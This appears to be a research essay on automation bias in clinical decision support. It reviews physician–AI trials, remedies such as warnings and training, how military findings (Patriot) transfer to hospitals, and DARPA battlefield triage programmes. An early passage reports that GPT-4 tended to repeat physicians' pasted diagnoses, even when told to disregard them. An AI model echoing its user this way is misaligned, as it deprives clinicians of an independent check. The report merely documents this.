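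In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had seventy American physicians diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4. The researchers had instructed it to compare its analysis with the physician's and point out where they disagreed. One group saw GPT-4's analysis first and averaged 85%. The other group answered first, averaging 75%, and rose to 82% after seeing the analysis. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

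GPT-4 alone scored about 87%, so it isn't surprising that more influence from it helped. The trial had no planted errors, so it can't show how much harm seeing the AI first would do when the AI is wrong. Among physicians who answered first, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the analysis and fell in 12 (about 8% of cases).

When physicians answered first, GPT-4's second opinion was less independent, because they pasted their answers into the program along with the case and GPT-4 tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in GPT-4's list 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when GPT-4 had. Telling GPT-4 to disregard the physician's answer didn't always work. It would be safer to let the model finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer, and to show the physician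 that analysis only after they have answered.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice seems to add little time. The veterinary radiologists took no longer when they answered first, and Everett and colleagues' physicians took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds against 631), a difference that could be due to chance. The delay may be longer when radiologists look for lung nodules. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a review of research on this task, reports that radiologists who read the scan before seeing the AI's marks took longer than those who saw the marks from the start, but found about two percentage points more nodules.

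People sometimes overrule software that gives the first opinion. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second radiologist reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the final decision was right were about twice as high if the opinion came from the AI than if it came from a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8%, against 85.0% with a colleague) because the AI raised more false alarms.

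### Warnings, courses and practice with failures

A warning is the easiest remedy to apply, since it takes one sentence. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested two kinds of warning in three experiments. Participants without medical expertise classified images of invented tissue by whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI labelled each of 60 samples and was wrong on ten, always those with the same 40/60 mix of colours.

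| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Errors where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| 2 (198 online participants) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% |
| | No warning | 30% |
| 3 (243 online participants) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% |
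| | No warning | 35% |
| | The same warning, but no AI help | 4% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy. On average, stating the error rate did better, but the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant. The general warning worked in the second experiment but barely worked in the third, which repeated the second. People who got the warning still made eight times as many errors as people who had no AI.

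The warnings didn't make people less accurate when the AI was right, but that is reassuring only for tasks like this one, where people could see the right answer for themselves. If warned, a physician who can't judge the AI's advice would reject good advice along with the bad.

There is little evidence that general courses on AI reduce over-trust. Physicians in Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial were still susceptible to wrong advice after a 20-hour course. Those in the 2026 trial had at least ten hours of training, and the coloured signal still helped them. Neither trial had an untrained group, so a course may help somewhat, but it clearly leaves plenty of over-trust that other remedies could reduce.

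Practice on cases where the aid fails can show physicians when to trust it less, whereas a general warning only tells them to trust it less. This is the specificity that Lee and See describe. Practice can also make up for how rarely failures occur. Software that is wrong on 1.5% of scans makes about 30 errors in 2,000 scans. If the hospital collects those errors, a physician could study them in an afternoon instead of encountering them over many months.

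The evidence on what reduces over-trust is mostly indirect. Stringham and colleagues' descriptions of a language model's weaknesses helped most people anticipate its failures, but misled them on some topics. Vicente and Matute cite experiments in which people followed an AI less after seeing it fail early on, but warn that a bad first impression can discourage people from using a helpful aid. In Beck and colleagues' experiment with emissions figures, starting with three wrong suggestions made no measurable difference.

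People therefore probably need to find out that the aid failed and what those cases had in common, not just experience the failures. If the errors have no recognisable pattern, people can only learn general caution from practice. They also need to revise what they have learned when an update changes which cases the aid gets wrong.

### Answering for accuracy

*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* lists emphasizing human accountability as one possible way to prevent automation bias. People who must answer for their results have a reason to check them. The experiments with airline pilots and with Liu and Wu's physicians give this limited support, since only the reminder at the moment of disagreement seemed to help.

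Motivation can't help people who wouldn't recognise the error if they looked. The effect of accountability also depends on what people are accountable for. If they are accountable for accuracy, rejecting right advice and following wrong advice count equally. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, a physician should then override it only if they are more than 19 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. Suppose the hospital demands an explanation only when a physician departs from the aid, so that rejecting right advice causes them five times as much trouble as following wrong advice. To protect themselves, they should now override only if that ratio is above 95. If a court instead punishes following wrong advice five times as severely as rejecting right advice, the threshold falls to 3.8, and the physician has a reason to reject a lot of good advice.

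Prison officials in Catalonia may face such lopsided incentives. They confirm or change the ratings of RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether inmates will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues cite reports that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials may over-trust the system, but they probably expect more blame for releasing someone who reoffends than for holding someone who wouldn't have, so they could confirm a high rating without believing it.

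### The remedies compared

A hospital should choose a remedy for the error it actually has. If its physicians already ignore good advice, most of the remedies in this table would make that worse:

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Strength of evidence | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure and coloured signal | Commission | Moderate: one randomised trial with 72 physicians and planted errors | Less checking when the signal isn't red |
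| Withholding doubtful advice | Commission, mainly unnecessary treatment | Moderate: one randomised experiment with 259 clinicians and a nearly perfect filter | Omission: more untreated conditions than with no aid |
| Own judgement first | Commission | Moderate: several experiments agree, mostly with laypeople | More right advice rejected; sometimes slower |
| Advice first | Under-trust | Weak: one trial with 70 physicians, and a gain on only part of the score | More influence for wrong advice |
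| Warning about errors | Commission | Weak: mixed results with laypeople on an easy task | Possible general distrust where people can't judge the advice |
| General AI course | All three, in principle | Very weak: no comparison with untrained physicians | Physicians' time, and possibly false confidence |
| Practice with the aid's failures | All three, if the errors have a pattern | Weak: mostly indirect | Lessons that go out of date or that people apply too widely |
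| Accountability for accuracy | Commission and omission | Weak: mostly no detectable effect | Defensive decisions if only one kind of error brings blame |

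## Which military findings carry over to clinical decision support?

Mechanisms of over-trust found in research on pilots and soldiers may well operate in hospitals too. One example is people's tendency to look at less of the evidence once a machine has given them an answer. But rates measured in that research, such as the share of wrong advice that people follow, could be entirely different in hospitals.

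Suppose *e* is the share of cases in which an aid is wrong, *f* the share of wrong advice that people act on, and *u* the share of those mistakes that nobody corrects before they do harm. Then

harmful errors per case = *e* × *f* × *u*

Even if over-trust has the same mechanism in both settings, the rate of harmful errors in a hospital can't be calculated from the rate in a military system. Consider a hypothetical weapon system that is wrong in 1% of cases, with a crew that acts on 80% of its wrong advice and can't undo anything. This causes 8 harmful errors per 1,000 cases. Hypothetical hospital software is wrong in 5% of cases and physicians act on 40% of its wrong advice, but colleagues and later tests catch four out of five of the resulting mistakes, which leaves 4 harmful errors per 1,000 cases.

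Applying a military finding to medicine requires either a clinical study that found the same thing or a reason to think that the differences between the settings don't affect it. The same caution applies within medicine. Sánchez considers the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues internally sound, but warns against generalising its figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, nobody has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during a live scan, so the warnings about ultrasound are extrapolated from mammograms, chest X-rays and pathology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes more generally that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

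### How the settings differ

"The clinic" covers very different kinds of work, so this table compares a Patriot crew with two physicians:

| | Patriot crew, 2003 | Emergency physician with head-scan software | Physician choosing a long-term drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | About a minute or less | Minutes | Often days |
| Rarity of the real target or disease | 9 missiles engaged, 41,000 friendly flights | Perhaps 1 bleed in 100 scans | Not rare: most of these patients need some treatment |
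| Feedback on outcomes | Quick after a launch, but launches are rare | Late, and sometimes only at another hospital | Slow and hard to interpret |
| Reversibility | Almost none after launch | Partial: the hospital can recall the patient | Usually good: the physician can change the drug |
| Independent evidence | Very little | The images and the examination | History, examination, tests and the patient's own account |
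| Training and turnover | Rote drills; soldiers soon move on | Long medical training, often little on the aid | The same |
| Who sets the norm of reliance | The Army | The hospital and its workload | The hospital, guidelines and sometimes an insurer |
| Adversary | Yes | Normally none | Normally none |

Time and independent evidence mainly affect *f*, and reversibility affects *u*. The physician choosing a long-term drug is much better placed than the crew on all three. The emergency physician is in between, with good evidence but not always the time to look at it.

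Decision aids can fail without an adversary, so this difference between military and medical settings matters less than one might expect. An enemy can try to deceive a radar, but neither of the Patriot shootdowns required deception. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how medical software may keep making confident predictions for patients who differ from those it learned from. A busy clinician may then accept a wrong report of low cancer risk and stop considering alternatives.

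On feedback, physicians are worse placed than the crew, which at least finds out quickly when it has shot down an ally.

An institution can also decide how far people rely on an aid, whatever they think of it. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, warn that a vendor may sell a product as decision support while clinicians under pressure to be productive use it for "decision substitution". In their example, software approves physical therapy at home for a patient who can't walk on level ground and lives in a building full of stairs, because it has no record of the stairs. A clinician could easily spot this mistake, but their power to correct it may depend on who pays. A lawsuit accuses the insurer UnitedHealthcare of using an algorithm that consistently chose the cheapest discharge plan.

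### Reviews that cover several fields

Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt published a systematic review of automation bias in 2012, and Goddard's doctoral thesis contains a fuller version. The review selected 74 studies from 13,821 papers. About 30 came from health care and about 26 from aviation, but only three were military. Much of what people call military evidence therefore comes from studies of pilots, or of students using a flight simulator.

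Goddard pooled four clinical experiments in which the computer was wrong. Participants made errors in 231 of 427 cases with the computer (54%) and in 172 of 407 without it (42%). The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). Wrong advice raised the risk of an error by about a quarter, but most of the errors made with the computer would probably have happened anyway. Three of the experiments concerned ECGs. The fourth fits less well, because it compared nurses who checked infusions against computer-generated orders with nurses who checked them against handwritten orders.

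The thesis also covers experiments that recorded physicians' answers before and after they used an aid. In one, the aid led them to the correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and away from it in 6%. Physicians can therefore show clear automation bias and still diagnose more accurately overall with the aid.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care. They found automation bias in people with a single task, typically a diagnostic one in which it was hard to verify whether the automation was right. They therefore questioned the common view in human factors that automation bias occurs only when people have several tasks at once.

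In the 1993 flight simulation, people whose only task was to monitor the system caught its failures very efficiently, but they just had to notice a malfunction on a display. Checking a diagnosis can require working through the whole case again, so having a single task may not protect a physician in the same way. One weakness in Lyell and Coiera's evidence is that few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

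*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) updated these reviews with 35 studies of AI published between 2015 and 2025, covering 19,774 participants. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations can make people accept an AI more readily but often don't improve their decisions, and that getting people to put more effort into verification is more promising. They treat automation bias and complacency as the same thing, which is convenient for a broad review but makes theirs less useful here, because the two don't carry over equally well to clinical decision support.

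### The findings one by one

| Military or aviation finding | Does it hold for clinical decision support? |
|---|---|
| People accept wrong advice | Yes, replicated in clinics, but at very different rates |
| People monitor poorly for rare failures | Plausible, but untested at realistic failure rates |
| Operators misjudge what the system will do next | Unlikely for aids that only advise, plausible for those that act |
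| An untrained crew has control in name only | Plausible in a different form, but untested |
| Skills fade | Tested in clinics, with conflicting results |

Of the military findings, the tendency to accept wrong advice has the best clinical support, because the evidence comes from ordinary care as well as experiments. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of ECGs that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians corrected most of these readings but accepted a quarter of them, and 10% of all the misread ECGs led to unnecessary drugs.

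Clinicians can trust wrong information from an automated system even after noticing that it conflicts with another source. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a hospital incident in which a member of the pharmacy staff accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, in the order system when the patient needed Dilantin, an epilepsy drug. The nurse saw that the medicine cabinet's display disagreed with the correct handwritten entry on the patient's medication record, but trusted the display. Like many Patriot operators, the nurse was using a system that was usually correct, but the nurse also had the right answer on paper, which those operators did not.

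The influence of an aid's advice on clinicians varies too much for any single figure to be useful. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when an aid suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. That gap of 22.5 percentage points is well below the 37 to 60 points in the mammography experiment. A third of the Danish physicians hardly responded to an AI's result.

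It is harder to judge whether poor monitoring of rare failures carries over to clinicians. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over. All of this can easily happen in a hospital. The study in which radiologists looked less at mammograms when the software marked nothing also suggests that the finding carries over, but its software missed a cancer in 14 of 60 mammograms, so its failures were not rare.

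In the invented head-scan example, the software misses one bleed for every 1,882 scans it leaves unflagged, so a realistic test of how physicians handle 100 missed bleeds would need about 188,000 unflagged scans. Physicians may do better than people who watch a gauge, because each scan is a separate case that someone has to sign off, which at least prompts them to look. An intensive-care nurse watching a monitor has a job much closer to the one in the laboratory.

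Confusion about what the system will do next is less likely to carry over. A program that only recommends drugs can't surprise a physician the way Patriot surprised the officer in the F-18 case, because nothing happens until the physician orders something. The finding could still apply to devices that act on their own, such as an automatic insulin pump, or to software that reorders the queue of patients. A milder form of this confusion may occur with advice, since the withheld predictions in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment seem to have misled some clinicians.

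The Army's failure with nominal control doesn't carry over directly to physicians. Patriot crews had the authority to intervene but lacked the training to know when they should, whereas physicians have years of training in the underlying task. But physicians may know very little about the particular aid, and a hospital that gives them too many cases can make their control nominal even if they are skilled. This account is plausible, and Saadeh and colleagues argue for something similar, but it is not yet an empirical finding. To test it, researchers would have to vary workload or the hospital's expectations and measure how often physicians overrule the aid when it is wrong and when it is right.

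The evidence on skill loss was never very strong outside medicine either. The colonoscopy studies conflict, but they are a better guide than inferences from pilots because they measured physicians doing their own work.

### Physicians who have time and doubts

A physician could reasonably object to most of this comparison. The Patriot crew saw a symbol on a screen and had a minute to act. A physician can examine the patient, order another test, ask a colleague or wait until tomorrow, and many physicians already doubt AI. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, a study of rapid triage decisions, physicians rated their trust in the software at a median of 4 out of 10. Several said that triage also depends on clinical experience and things one can't necessarily quantify.

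Some experiments support the objection. Goddard found several studies of image-reading software that reported no automation bias, even though people had the opportunity to show it. In one study, the software's false alarms were easy to dismiss because they generally looked different from what people would mistake for disease.

The objection is convincing for a physician choosing a long-term drug, but much less so for someone who reads images all day. A physician with forty scans to read in an hour has 90 seconds for each, not much more than the Patriot crew had. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) makes a similar point about bone marrow samples. Pathologists examine them under significant time pressure, the work is technically demanding, and software approved for clinical use carries authority. Hospitals want such software because they have too few specialists,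 so the people who are supposed to check it often have the least time to do so.

A low trust rating does not guarantee careful checking. Airline pilots in a simulator shut down an engine because of a warning that they later called insufficient.

The effect of time pressure is uncertain. Rosbach and colleagues describe earlier evidence on it as ambiguous, and their own experiment didn't resolve it. One study in Goddard's review found that people performed better when the task was harder, perhaps because they inspected the data more closely. Time pressure is a good reason to take the military evidence seriously in emergency and high-volume work, but that evidence can't replace measurements made in those settings.

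### What happened when medicine borrowed from aviation

Medicine has been copying aviation's safety methods for years. Most of these methods don't concern decision aids, but their record in medicine gives some idea of how well a practice from one setting carries over to another.

The best-known example is the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. The surgical team uses it before and after key stages of an operation to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the procedure and the number of sponges. *Evaluation of a countrywide implementation* reports that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients in the original study. But *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* reports that neither deaths nor complications fell significantly when hospitals in Ontario introduced the checklist. The Ontario study included 109,341 patients before the checklist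 and 106,360 after, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, so it should easily have detected a halving of the death rate.

*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviewed 25 studies of the checklist:

| Outcome | Studies | Significant fall | Significant rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complications | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Deaths | 18 | 4 | 1 |

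None of the studies in developed countries found a significant fall in deaths, while three-quarters of those in developing countries did. Hospitals that already did most of what was on the checklist may have had less to gain. But that can't fully explain the difference, since a large, well-equipped hospital in Chile later reported that the odds of dying fell by almost 30%. Only four of the 25 studies had a concurrent control group, and many hospitals introduced teamwork training together with the checklist, so it is hard to know how much the checklist itself reduced deaths.

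The teamwork training has a similar record. Airlines developed crew resource management to teach crews to communicate and challenge each other's mistakes. *Safety in Healthcare* cites a meta-analysis in which such training improved teamwork among health workers, but also notes that some researchers consider aviation a poor model for medicine. In 2012, *Crew resource management in the ICU* still described the evidence on medical errors and patients' outcomes as scarce, although its authors, including a surgeon who was also a retired air force pilot, favoured the training.

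Whole organisations have tried the same thing with safety management systems, which set out who is responsible for safety, how to find hazards and how to monitor performance. A 2012 review found that these systems improved safety in aviation, shipping and rail. *Implementation of safety management systems (SMS) in healthcare* (de Bell, Zhelev and colleagues, 2026) looked at five countries and found that only the Netherlands had explicitly adopted one for its hospitals. Some aspects of safety improved there, but implementation and results varied a lot.

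Methods with a good record in aviation have often had smaller or less consistent effects in medicine, and there is no obvious reason to expect remedies for over-trust to be different. Hospitals still have reason to borrow such methods, since the checklist probably helps some of them.

### Triage on the battlefield

Triage means deciding whom to treat first when there are more casualties than medics can handle. Battlefield triage aids support this medical decision under military conditions. *Smart Medical Evacuation Support System for the Military* describes one that uses sensors on soldiers to assign a triage level and alert medical staff. Its developers found that it could do both under conditions similar to real operations. They were testing whether the equipment works, so their results don't show whether medics would notice a wrong triage level.

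The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has run a larger competition for robots and drones that find and assess casualties. The University of Maryland's RoboScout team won the final (Violante, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*). According to DARPA's programme summary (2026), medics currently examine all casualties by hand, and the programme aims to have them examine only the priority ones.

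This would save a lot of time, but the aid would also determine which casualties the medic sees. Suppose there are 60 casualties and 12 need urgent care. The aid gives priority to 15 people, including 11 of those 12. At two minutes each, a medic can examine the priority group in half an hour instead of spending two hours on everyone, but the twelfth urgent casualty is among the 45 people nobody has examined. As in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, the aid influences what evidence the person sees. Using the aid may still be worthwhile, because the medic could save more lives with the extra hour and a half than would be lost by missing one casualty.

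DARPA's *Systems Competition* page says that part of the final scored how well the robots worked with medics. This is more useful than testing the robots alone, but a combined score could be high even if the medics never caught a robot's mistake.

Another DARPA programme, In the Moment, aimed to build algorithms that share the priorities of trusted people, and to use a numerical score of that similarity to establish appropriate trust (Turek, 2024, *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*). The priorities concern hard cases, often without a single right answer, such as whether to favour members of one's own unit, or whether to stay with current patients or search for more.

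The programme's published results include *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, in which McVay, de Visser and colleagues studied 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The researchers first measured each person's priorities, then showed them decisions by AI systems that matched those priorities to different degrees. People trusted the more similar systems more, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to delegate to either a matched system or an unadjusted one, they chose the matched one 85% of the time.

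These results show that similarity makes medics more willing to delegate, but not that their trust is appropriate. Trust should depend partly on whether the aid gets the facts right, and a system that shares a medic's values can still misjudge how badly someone is bleeding. McVay and colleagues don't report whether participants caught errors, and errors would be hard to define in scenarios designed to have several acceptable answers.

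Similarity can even increase trust in a decision that others would consider worse. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a thief who is more seriously injured than the person who tried to stop the theft. An unadjusted language model treats the thief first, but a model instructed to give weight to what people morally deserve treats the other person first because of their "moral merit". A medic who shares that view might be pleased with the answer, even though the more badly injured patient would have to wait.

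British military medics took part in related trials in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an announcement by the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, says that participants reviewed decisions by a supposed medic and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Concealing this is a sensible way to isolate the effect of shared priorities, but it leaves out how people feel about machines, which is a large part of over-trust and under-trust. UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reports that analysis of the results was still under way.

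Turek expects the research to lead eventually to fully automated triage decisions that people can veto, according to Army Technology. The medic would then have much the same role as a Patriot operator in automatic mode, and would need a reason to veto one decision and not another. A medic who has examined only the casualties the system selected will often lack such a reason.
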